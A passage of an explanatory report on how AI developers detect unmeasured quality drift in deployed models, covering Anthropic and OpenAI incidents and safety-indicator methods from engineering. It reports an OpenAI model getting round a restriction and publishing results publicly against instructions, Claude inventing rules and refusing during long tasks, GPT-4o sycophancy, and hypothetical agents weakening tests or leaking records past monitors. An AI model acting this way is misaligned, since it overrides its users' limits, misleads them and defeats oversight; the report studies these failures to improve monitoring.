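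The deletions may have left an earlier clue. Each one changed the text Claude had to process, so the servers could not reuse work they had stored. Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than they expected. The company says it manages this storage carefully, so the loss of reuse may have shown up in its operating data, but it doesn't say whether anyone noticed.

The last change was a system prompt instruction that Anthropic introduced on 16 April with the new model Opus 4.7. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and, unless a task needed more, 100 words in a final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline on the evaluations the team chose. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines of the prompt to see what each did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.7 and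 its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that one user found length instructions in the prompt afterwards.

The evidence that this instruction did harm is hard to judge because Anthropic gives no margin of error. If the 3 per cent drop is in percentage points and the success rate is around 80 per cent, a test would need roughly 1,500 questions for each version of the prompt before the drop was twice its standard error. Anyone who runs 20 evaluations should expect about one of them to show a difference of at least twice its standard error by chance. The same drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and deleting one instruction is easy, so the decision was sensible even if the effect remains somewhat uncertain.

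As in 2025, each change affected different people at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. It now wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have. It has also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt and to gradually roll out any change that might make Claude less capable.

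### Single actions and long sequences, July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for a very long time and had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use the model under monitoring, and they saw behavior that none of the existing evaluations had revealed. In one case, the model was told to post its programming benchmark results only to the company's internal chat. It spent an hour getting around a restriction at which earlier models had given up, and also published the results publicly on GitHub.

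Many safeguards for AI assistants examine one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. When a model works for days, these checks leave out the combined effect of its actions. For example, an office assistant might be allowed to read the payroll file and post in the company chat. A monitor that checks only whether each kind of action is allowed will approve both actions, whether the assistant posts a lunch menu or everyone's salary.

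OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions so far. If the sequence seems to be heading past a limit the user set, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company also wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, a kind of drift that short tests end too early to show.

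Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were low-severity. It gives no counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

In this case, staff found the problem before any customer had the model. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results from GitHub, but several people outside the company had already seen them and used the method in their own entries to the benchmark.

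### Goblins, November 2025 to April 2026

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the clearest and least serious published example of unmeasured drift. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. No evaluation score fell and no training metric jumped. Users complained that the model addressed them in an oddly familiar way, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and the use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

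This did not seem alarming, but the numbers rose again a few months later with GPT-5.4. This time, staff compared users who had chosen different personalities for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had been giving higher scores to answers with creatures in them, and the mentions had spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March and removed the reward from training. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

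The company did not count how often the word "goblin" appeared because nobody had thought to do so. Counting a word in millions of responses costs almost nothing, identifies no one and requires no ground truth.

### Why the indicators missed these changes

The causes fall into four groups, and several cases belong to more than one.

Sometimes nobody measured the variable that got worse, as with goblins and with sycophancy in the launch process. This was also largely true of the long-running model, where the checks covered single actions but the harm came from the sequence of actions. OpenAI responded in each case by adding an indicator, but only after someone had noticed the problem in some other way.

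A company can also measure the right variable on the wrong users or sessions. Anthropic's staff used Claude Code every day, but often not the version its customers had, and the deletion bug occurred only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour. Similarly, the evaluations that missed the harm from the length limit covered the wrong tasks.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, may be another example. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported on behalf of the Codex team that an investigation of user complaints had found no single large cause, only some smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour. Fitch, a user, disagrees. His *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a fault that OpenAI released on 1 October 2025 and that was still there after the investigation ended. It changed the settings under which Codex ran other programs, without producing an obvious error message. Fitch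 says it occurred only in the released version, on computers with certain set-ups. He reported it on 8 January 2026, more than three months after it appeared. This is his own account of his discovery, and it doesn't establish how much of the general dissatisfaction the fault explains.

Averaging hides other changes, as it did while the routing error affected 0.8 per cent of requests. *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice on OpenAI's public status page about an incident on 27 October, includes a standing note that the company reports availability across all customer tiers, models and types of error, and that an individual customer's experience may differ. The obvious remedy is to split the figures by group, which is how OpenAI traced the goblins to one personality.

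Averages over time can mislead in the same way. In a preliminary reply to a user's complaint, Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team described five sessions in which every request had used the high effort setting. He reported that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, and that its answers were correct on turns with deep reasoning. Neither a record of the setting nor the average amount of reasoning in a session would have shown this.

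Finally, a company may have the relevant information and give it too little weight. OpenAI knew that its testers had doubts about GPT-4o. Anthropic knew that medium effort made Claude slightly less capable, but misjudged how much its users would mind. More indicators might not have changed either decision.

Only some of these cases are uninstrumented drift in the strict sense. The goblins qualify, and sycophancy more or less does, since a feeling that a model is slightly off is not a measurement with a baseline. The long-running model's behaviour is a borderline case, because no evaluation covered it but people were watching the model's sessions. With the infrastructure bugs and the deletion bug, the companies had quality indicators, but these were too noisy or measured the wrong things. The change in reasoning effort doesn't qualify at all, because Anthropic had measured its effect and told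 users about it.

### Users and testers as detectors

In most of these cases, people noticed the problem before any indicator showed it. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the faults in Claude Code. Such reports are especially useful because nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. Users who find Claude forgetful will complain even if nobody is measuring forgetfulness.

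Some users build their own indicators. Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD, analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports her finding that Claude had begun researching less before editing code. Cases in which it gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day. The timing fits the 4 March change in reasoning effort, although a daily count can also rise because people use the tool more.

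Laurenzo blamed a different change, which had hidden Claude's reasoning from users since February. Cherny replied that this change affected only what appeared on the screen and did not reduce the reasoning. According to InfoQ, the symptoms she described match the three causes Anthropic later identified, but Anthropic's account does not verify every claim she made. She could detect a fault from her data but could not isolate it.

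Complaints are also slow and noisy. In both of its investigations, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing early complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Telling users when something has changed helps, because they can then say whether a problem began before or after the change. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to describe even small updates.

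Some faults produce few complaints. People may enjoy flattery, as the A/B test of GPT-4o suggests, and in automated work there may be nobody to notice a fault. A programmer quoted by InfoQ observed that a person at the keyboard sees a drop in quality at once and can correct it, but in an automated process the drop may stay hidden until several tasks later.

Users can be right that a model is performing badly but wrong about why. In late November 2026, users accused Anthropic of having trained Claude to sabotage their work, and the cause of the problems they reported remained in dispute. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) notes that the complaints covered a range of uses, including AI research. According to El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos*, a company spokesman attributed much of the behaviour to excessive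 caution, in which Claude sticks to rules it has made up during long tasks. He also acknowledged that a fault in an earlier model, Fable 5, had made its answers about AI research worse, and that Anthropic had deliberately limited a later version's abilities in that field. Some users cited Claude's own admissions as evidence. Drew Breunig, the founder of a software company, objected that such admissions prove nothing, because a model confronted after a disappointing session will usually apologise whatever it did.

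Expert testers can catch a problem before launch, while customers can complain only afterward. But there are few testers, and they spend limited time with each model, so they are more likely to notice a general change of tone than a fault that affects one request in a hundred.

### How far the published cases can be generalised

These cases are a selected sample. A company has to notice a problem before it can describe it, and it is probably more willing to publish an explanation when many customers have already complained. That alone would make user complaints look like the usual way of finding faults. When an indicator worked and engineers stopped a bad update, the company usually had nothing to explain in public, so we can't use these accounts to estimate how often indicators fail.

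The selection also favours harms that users notice. Programmers who use Claude Code all day quickly notice when it gets worse, and some can prove it from their own records. A customer who leaves a chat with a false belief about a guarantee may never find out, and so won't report it. If many changes of that kind have occurred, they are probably missing from the published record. All the cases in the table come from two companies. The dates for each case run from the start of the problem to its main fix.

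| What got worse | What had looked good | Who noticed | How long it lasted | Why the indicators missed it | What the company added or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o became sycophantic | Offline evaluations, A/B test | Some testers sensed a problem before launch, then users | 24 to 28 April 2025, when the rollback began | Not measured; testers' doubts outweighed | Sycophancy evaluations; behaviour can block a launch |
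| Anthropic: requests went to the wrong servers | Benchmarks | Users | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Averaged away; no continuous evaluation on live systems | Continuous evaluations on live systems |
| Anthropic: wrong characters in answers | Benchmarks | Users saw symptoms; Anthropic found the cause | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Noisy evaluations; Claude often recovers from mistakes | A test for unexpected characters |
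| Anthropic: the likeliest word sometimes vanished | Benchmarks | Anthropic for one model, users for another | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Noisy evaluations; an intermittent fault | An exact calculation in place of an approximate one |
| Anthropic: Claude Code reasoned less | Speed, with only slightly lower scores | Users | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Measured and outweighed | Gradual rollouts and broader evaluations |
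| Anthropic: Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | Code reviews, software tests, use by staff | Users | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Wrong versions and sessions | More staff on the public version |
| Anthropic: a length limit hurt coding | The first set of evaluations | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Wrong tasks | Broad evaluations for every prompt change |
| OpenAI: a long-running model overstepped its instructions | Evaluations designed for shorter tasks | Staff, in limited internal use | No dates published | Single actions measured, sequences not | A monitor that reads the whole sequence |
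| OpenAI: goblins spread through the answers | Evaluations and training metrics | Users and a safety researcher | November 2025 to spring 2026 | Not measured | Tools for auditing behaviour |

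## The first view: derive the indicators from a list of hazards

Staff at OpenAI had discussed sycophancy before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but nothing in the launch process measured it. To avoid this kind of omission, safety engineers and risk managers start with the harms, trace how each could happen, and assign an indicator to each path. The resulting list shows which known hazards have no measurement.

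Their best argument is that collecting data without such a list works badly, even in large amounts. NASA was recording 600 metrics a month on its Space Shuttle programme just before it lost Columbia. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, writes in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015) that none of them helped to predict the loss. She adds that industry has spent decades looking for general warning signs, such as a maintenance backlog, with little progress. She would instead derive each system's indicators from what could go wrong with it.

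A list of hazards also records what each indicator is for. Before the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, someone turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool, most likely to save money. The plant then raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. Raising a threshold is harder to justify when the hazard it guards against is written next to it. But a list would not have been enough at Bhopal, because an audit two years earlier had noted most of the practices that led to the leak, and Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone corrected them.

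### Monitoring the assumptions

Leveson's method starts with losses and ends with things to check. Here it is with the shop's assistant as the example:

1. Name the losses to prevent. One is that customers lose money by acting on wrong answers.
2. Name the *hazards*, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. One is that the assistant promises refunds the shop will not pay.
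3. Draw who controls what, and what information each controller receives. The shop's managers set the refund policy, an engineer gives the assistant a copy, and the assistant answers customers.
4. For each control action, ask how it could produce the hazard. Someone might omit the action, take it when it is unsafe, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Here, the engineer might update the assistant's copy late or never.
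5. Design protections, and write down the assumptions on which they depend. One is that the assistant's copy of the policy matches the current policy.
6. For each assumption that could fail, specify an indicator: the assumption it tests, how to check it, when to check it, and what to do if the assumption turns out to be false.

The shop could run a nightly script that compares the two copies and, if they differ, sends all refund questions to human staff. This script would have raised an alarm within a day of the refund period changing in March, because it uses information from outside the conversations. It also costs almost nothing to run and doesn't require reading anyone's messages.

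Leveson had earlier documented the assumptions behind TCAS, a device that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers required it to handle aircraft closing on each other at up to 1,200 knots, because they assumed that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600. They also assumed that there would never be more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, a density they expected traffic to reach by 1990 and not exceed for the next 20 years. Because this was a forecast, someone had to keep checking the actual traffic density.

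The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows what can happen when nobody checks the assumptions that safety depends on. The onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) and a ground controller gave conflicting instructions. The safety arrangement assumed that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would follow TCAS in a conflict, and that airlines would train them to do so. Leveson reports that the control centre had been leaving one controller alone at night for some time, and that the airline had long failed to give the training. Nobody had checked whether pilots followed TCAS. Staff rosters and training records would have revealed the staffing and training problems without any new sensor.

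Leveson decides which assumptions to monitor by asking only whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She distrusts estimates of how likely an assumption is to fail. One type of failure in the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries was assumed to happen once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate.

The drawback of this rule is that it produces a long list. An early version of the method, applied to a new safety authority at NASA, produced a list of 250 risks. Most did not need continual monitoring, because NASA could prevent them or prepare for them in advance.

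The evidence that the method finds better indicators is thin. Dokas and colleagues, who extended it, tried it on a drinking-water treatment plant and identified 43 warning signs, six of which the plant was already using. Managers and staff thought 14 were important enough to add to their safety system. This suggests that the method finds signs that practitioners have missed and consider worth adding, but we don't know whether the 14 signs prevented any accidents. Leveson calls her own experience with TCAS anecdotal. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) claims that many industries, especially aviation, have used the systems approach to reduce accidents significantly. But the approach also includes other measures, such as safer designs, so the indicators may account for only part of any reduction.

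### Risk indicators and control indicators

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adapt risk management practices from industries such as nuclear power for developers of the most capable AI models. Most of the team works at SaferAI, which also rates AI companies' safety policies. Their framework uses two kinds of indicator. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for how large a risk is, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* is a proxy for how well the protections work, such as the share of forbidden requests that a filter stops.

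A developer first sets a *risk tolerance*, the most risk it will accept, preferably expressed as a probability and a severity. It then models how the harm could happen, step by step, and asks experts to estimate the probability of each step. From this it derives pairs of thresholds, one for a risk indicator and one for a control indicator. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its threshold too. If it can't, development stops until it can.

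Fixing any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third. In the simplest case, write a for the yearly chance of a harm without protections, m for the share of such harms that the protections prevent, and T for the tolerance. The developer needs

a × (1 − m) ≤ T, and therefore m ≥ 1 − T/a.

If *a* is 5 per cent and *T* is 1 per cent, the protections must prevent at least 80 per cent of these harms. If a more capable model raises *a* to 10 per cent, the protections must prevent at least 90 per cent. A developer that cannot improve its protections must limit the model's capability or admit that it is accepting more risk.

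Campos and colleagues want developers to keep a *risk register*, a document with an entry for every known risk. Suppose the shop's engineers also use a coding agent, which writes software for the website and runs commands on the shop's computers. An entry for one of the agent's risks could look like the following, in which the numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The agent sends customer records to an outside address |
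| Owner | Head of engineering |
| Risk level | 5 per cent a year without protections, 1 per cent with them |
| Key risk indicator | Share of test sessions in which the agent tries to send out fake customer records; threshold 0.5 per cent |
| Key control indicator | Share of staged transfers that the outgoing filter blocks; currently 86 per cent |
| Link between the two | If the agent reaches 0.5 per cent, the filter must block at least 80 per cent, which leaves a risk of 1 per cent a year |
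| Action plan | Repeat both tests weekly and after every update; if the filter falls short, the owner removes the agent's access to customer records the same day |

The 5 per cent figure is the hardest to justify. Justifying it means estimating the yearly chance of a leak from the agent's behaviour in tests, and the shop has no history of leaks by coding agents to base the estimate on. The staged transfers may also be easier to block than real ones. In an example that Campos and colleagues call fictional, a score of 60 per cent on the hacking benchmark Cybench requires a certain level of security. They concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a control threshold keeps risk within the tolerance.

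This conflicts with Leveson, who wants to keep probabilities out of the decision about what to monitor. Her objection is especially strong for AI, because new models differ from old ones and people keep finding new uses for them. But her approach provides no way to decide how good the filter must be. An operator could use her rule to decide whether a risk belongs in the register, then use a rough estimate to set the threshold, as long as it treats the estimate as another assumption to check. If the filter stopped three real leaks in a month, the 5 per cent would need revising at once.

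### A matrix of hazards and indicators

Once the shop has a list of hazards and a set of indicators, it can compare them in a grid like the one below. A 1 means the hazard would push the indicator out of its normal range early enough for someone to act, and a 0 means it would not.

| What the coding agent might do | Failed tests | Deletion commands | Traffic to unknown addresses | Errors on the website |
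|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break a working feature | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete customer records | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Send a password to an outside address | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Send customer records to an outside address | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weaken a test so that faulty code passes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is empty, so none of the four indicators covers that hazard. The number of failed tests might even fall, which would look like progress. The shop could add a fifth indicator that counts how many existing tests the agent edits or removes.

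The two rows about outside addresses are identical. Both hazards are detectable, but an engineer who sees unusual traffic can't tell which one has occurred. This matters because a leaked password needs changing immediately, while leaked customer records may mean informing the customers. A program that searches outgoing traffic for the shop's own passwords would separate the two rows.

The grid also sets a minimum number of indicators. Four yes-or-no indicators can produce 15 different patterns besides all zeros, so they can distinguish at most 15 hazards. To distinguish the 250 risks in the NASA case, an operator would need at least eight indicators, since seven give only 127 patterns. In practice the operator would need many more, because with only eight, real hazards would rarely all produce different patterns.

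Each 1 is an assumption. The shop expects the deletion of customer records to raise the count of deletion commands, but the count won't rise if the agent only changes which files it deletes, as in Nagaraj and Lee's example.

Each row of the grid also covers only one hazard. If the agent weakens a test and then breaks the feature it covers, the 1 under failed tests in the top row becomes a 0, and the shop learns of the fault only from errors on the live website. An operator can add rows for such combinations, but five hazards make ten pairs, and 250 make more than 31,000.

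### Three Mile Island and Texas City

Official inquiries into two industrial accidents describe indicators that measured the wrong thing although the hazard was known.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators took a light in the control room to mean that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the accident found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The engineers had therefore known the hazard and added an indicator for it, but they placed it at the wrong point on the path from the signal to the valve.

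In Leveson's terms, the light depended on the assumption that a valve closes when it receives the signal, and that assumption had already failed once at this plant. A sensor on the valve itself would have tested it.

Another indicator, the water level in the pressurizer (the tank below the valve), then misled the operators. They had learned to watch this level and feared that the system was filling with too much water, so they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The reactor core was in fact short of water, and the commission concluded that it would have escaped damage if they had left the emergency cooling alone. Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms had gone off, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Adding an alarm for every hazard on a long list could create the same problem.

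The commission also criticised the hazard analysis. Regulators had focused on large breaks in the cooling system, even though a 1974 study had shown that small ones, like the one at Three Mile Island, were much more likely and could have the same consequences. In licensing, regulators looked mainly at single failures, so operators had no training for two systems failing independently. Both criticisms concern how people ranked and combined hazards they already knew about.

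On 23 March 2005, too much liquid entered a processing unit at BP's refinery in Texas City. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025), a drum rapidly overfilled and the liquid shot out of its stack, then exploded. The Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that 15 people died and 180 were injured. Leveson writes that the operators believed the level in the unit was below its limit, and that the tank had no sensors above the maximum fill level. The instruments therefore could not measure the level once it became dangerous.

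The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, a measure with a similar weakness. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that the board's investigators found this drew attention away from rare but catastrophic accidents. OSHA had made only one planned inspection of the refinery's process safety, in 1998, although the site had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005.

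Injury rates mostly count frequent accidents, such as falls, which have different causes from explosions. If the yearly chance of an explosion at a refinery doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, there will still be no explosion in 98 years out of 100, and the injury rate will look the same as before. An investigation of accidents at another BP site, Grangemouth in Scotland, had warned in 2003 that companies' focus on personal injuries may give them a false sense of safety. After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP's senior executives to use new indicators of safety performance.

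These inquiries support tracing each hazard to a measurement, because in both cases no one had asked what the indicator would read if the hazard occurred. They can't show how often asking this would prevent an accident. Investigators already knew the outcome when they decided which readings mattered, and no one investigates plants that had equally poor indicators but no explosion.

### What AI developers have written down

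Twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks for catastrophic risks by late 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them on 65 criteria taken from the framework of Campos and colleagues. A score of 10 per cent on a criterion means that a company's framework barely mentions the topic, and 50 per cent means that it covers the topic moderately well. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

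| What the framework should contain | How the 12 companies scored |
|---|---|
| Numerical thresholds for risk indicators | Eight at 10 per cent or below |
| Monitoring of outside changes that affect risk | Ten at 10 per cent or below |
| Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | None above 10 per cent |
| Reasons why the thresholds keep risk within the tolerance | None above 50 per cent |
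| The assumptions behind evidence that a dangerous model is safe | Ten at 10 per cent or below |
| A process for finding unknown kinds of risk | None above 10 per cent |

Companies defined many thresholds with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help to an attacker would be meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research was more precise. It was an improvement equal to a whole model generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company gave a figure for its safeguards against misuse, such as the maximum share of attempts that may get past them, so an outsider can't tell whether a safeguard has failed.

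The scores warrant caution. SaferAI carried out the assessment, and three of the assessors helped write the framework that supplied its criteria, so a low score partly measures distance from SaferAI's own proposals. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues scored documents, which may describe more or less than a company does, and gave credit for having a process without judging its quality. Some of the documents have since changed. Anthropic, for example, replaced its policy in February 2026. But it is easy to check whether a document contains a numerical threshold, so that part of the assessment leaves little room for opinion.

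California's SB 53 may discourage developers from setting precise thresholds. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A threshold that nobody can measure is hard to violate, so developers have a reason to keep their thresholds vague unless regulators insist on numbers.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers a different group, the providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. It requires them to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. It largely lets providers choose which data to collect. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

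### Hazards that nobody listed

The obvious objection is that a list contains only hazards that somebody thought of. For example, a careful team at OpenAI could have listed hundreds of hazards in 2025 without including goblins.

Defenders can reply that a check on an assumption will detect its failure even when nobody foresaw the cause. The shop's nightly script compares two copies of the refund policy, so it will raise an alarm if managers change the policy, an engineer restores an old backup, or a faulty program cuts off the last paragraph. Its designer need not have imagined any of these. Leveson makes the related point that engineers can often guard against a hazard without knowing all its causes, though perhaps less efficiently.

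This reply would have helped in two of Anthropic's cases. Without foreseeing the routing error of August 2025, Anthropic could have written down the assumption that every request goes to a server set up for it. A count of requests sent to the wrong kind of server would normally be zero, so even a small share would have stood out. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning only once after a long break, and a count of deletions per session could have exposed the bug on the first day. Both assumptions are easy to write down now, but it's less clear that anyone would have picked them out beforehand from thousands of others.

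The reply is weaker for assumptions people don't notice they are making. Leveson's fourth step helps because its list of ways an action can go wrong makes engineers consider cases they would otherwise skip. But the step still starts from a drawing of the system, so an influence missing from the drawing will probably be missing from the assumptions too.

Some assumptions are also nearly as hard to check as the hazard. The A/B test of GPT-4o relied on the assumption that people like replies that are good for them. To check that, OpenAI would have had to find out how users were doing weeks after they took the model's advice.

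Monitoring assumptions helps with a new hazard only if the hazard breaks an assumption already on the list. Campos and colleagues therefore add *open-ended red teaming*, in which experts probe a model for problems without a fixed list of risks. In their example, a risk assessment of a model that can read very long inputs might cover only the dangerous biology the model learned in training and overlook what it could learn from documents a user supplies. Testers who find such a gap can add it to the list, and Leveson likewise wants every surprise to prompt a review of why the indicators missed it. Both procedures lengthen the list over time, but only after someone notices the first case.

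The goblin case shows a limit of the reply. An engineer might well have written down that a reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality should not affect its other personalities. But checking this would have required deciding what to compare, and nobody had a reason to choose the word "goblin". The engineer could have avoided that choice by comparing how often every word appeared before and after the update.

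## The second view: watch broad statistics for any departure from normal

Comparing the use of every word before and after an update would have turned up "goblin" even if no one had thought to check for it. Some teams apply the same idea to the whole system. They record as many signals as they can, use a period when the system worked well as the baseline, and investigate any departure from it.

The case for this approach is that nobody can list every way an AI system might fail. By comparing one period with another, a team can detect a fault it didn't predict, as long as the fault changes some signal the team has recorded. For example, a misconfiguration at Anthropic put Thai words into English answers. A routine comparison of the characters used in answers to questions in each language could have shown this, even if nobody had foreseen it. These comparisons also don't require known correct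 answers, so they can begin on the first day, and software does nearly all the work.

This approach works better for accidental changes than for deliberate ones. OpenAI wanted its April 2025 update to change how GPT-4o wrote. A comparison with the previous version would have shown many differences, most of them intended, and someone would still have had to notice that one of the differences was flattery.

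### Comparing two periods

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a *reference window*, a period when the system worked acceptably, such as last February.
2. Choose a *current window*, such as the past seven days.
3. For each signal, calculate how far the current distribution is from the reference distribution.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Banks commonly measure the distance with the *population stability index* (PSI), which they use to check whether today's borrowers resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. Sort the records into groups, and write q for a group's share in the reference window and p for its share now. Then

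PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q).

The index is zero if every share is the same as before, and otherwise positive. In January, the share of the shop's customers who were promised a refund rose from 40 to 60 per cent. With two groups, promised and not promised,

PSI = (0.6 − 0.4) · ln(0.6 / 0.4) + (0.4 − 0.6) · ln(0.4 / 0.6) = 0.081 + 0.081 ≈ 0.16.

Sources differ on whether 0.16 is a large change. It is small under the rule of thumb in a survey by du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, which reserves "substantial" for 0.25 and above. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, sets that threshold at 0.2. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends that a bank recalibrate its model above 0.10. These thresholds are conventions and don't measure how much damage a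 change of that size does.

The index also depends on the amount of data. If the shop sorts 200 conversations into 20 equally common topics, chance alone will produce an index of about 0.1 on average. A significance test allows for sample size, but in large samples it can flag changes too small to matter in practice. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's customers goes from 50 to 50.5 per cent, with 100,000 customers in each sample. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.15 per cent and so rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable. The PSI for the same change is 0.0001.

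Every distance is more sensitive to some changes than to others. Suppose "goblin" appears in one reply in 10,000 and then becomes 175 per cent more common, the increase OpenAI found in ChatGPT. The PSI for replies with and without the word is about 0.0002, far below any of the thresholds. Another measure in the survey takes the largest relative change in any group, here 175 per cent. It would flag this change, along with many harmless changes in other rare words. So an operator who avoids choosing a word to track still has to choose a distance, and that choice partly determines which changes they detect.

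The index also depends on the reference window. If refund promises rise by one percentage point a week for 20 weeks, from 40 to 60 per cent, the index reaches 0.16 when measured against the original reference, but never exceeds about 0.0004 when the shop compares each week only with the week before.

A fixed reference avoids this, but ordinary change then accumulates until the alarm never stops. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) trained a simple model on Lending Club loans from 2008 and compared each later year with 2008, using 1.37 million loans. Without any artificial fault in the data, two of the four monitors had exceeded their thresholds by 2009, and all four exceeded them in every year from 2012. The combined alarm was then at its maximum, so it didn't change even when Solozobov added large amounts of noise to the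 borrowers' details. The old model may well have become less accurate, since the default rate rose from 13 per cent in 2009 to 27 per cent in 2017, but the alarms would have looked the same if it hadn't.

### Combinations of variables

Some faults leave every chart unchanged. Suppose half of the shop's customers write in English and half in French, and the assistant replies in the customer's language. A fault then makes it pick the language at random. Half of the questions and half of the replies are still in English, so both charts look normal, but half of the customers now get a reply in the wrong language.

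A *multivariate test*, which examines several variables together, can detect this. One kind trains a classifier on records from both the reference and current windows to predict which window each record came from. The classifier will be right half the time if it gets only the language of the question or only that of the reply. With both, it can assign every mismatched pair to the current window and the rest to the reference window, which makes it right 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy reliably above 50 per cent means that the two windows differ.

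The engineers don't have to suspect the language settings for this to work. With 50 variables there are 1,225 pairs they could chart, and the classifier can use any of them, or combinations of three or more. But it usually needs more data than a single chart, and a high score doesn't show which combination has changed.

### Changes that leave no trace in the inputs

The index was 0.16 in January because of data drift. A harmless rush to return gifts had changed the pattern of questions, P(X). The new refund rule in March was concept drift. It changed only which answers are correct, P(Y|X), so the index would have stayed near zero.

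As the formula for the error rate showed, no statistic computed from the questions and the model's answers would respond to that change. Adding the model's stated confidence would not help, because an unchanged model derives it from the inputs. A detector that raised false alarms on 1 per cent of days before the change will still raise alarms on 1 per cent of days after it, so its chance of detecting the change is no better than its chance of a false alarm. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) concludes that, without correct answers, a monitor can in practice detect only data drift and mixtures of the two kinds.

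*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) illustrates this with card fraud, where a bank may not learn for months whether a payment was fraudulent. Solozobov calls this wait the *blind period* and simulates periods of 30 to 180 days. The study divides 590,540 online transactions over 182 days into six 30-day windows and trains a simple fraud model on the first. Three kinds of monitor then compare the other five windows with the first, using the model's scores, its uncertainty and 52 transaction features, such as the amount.

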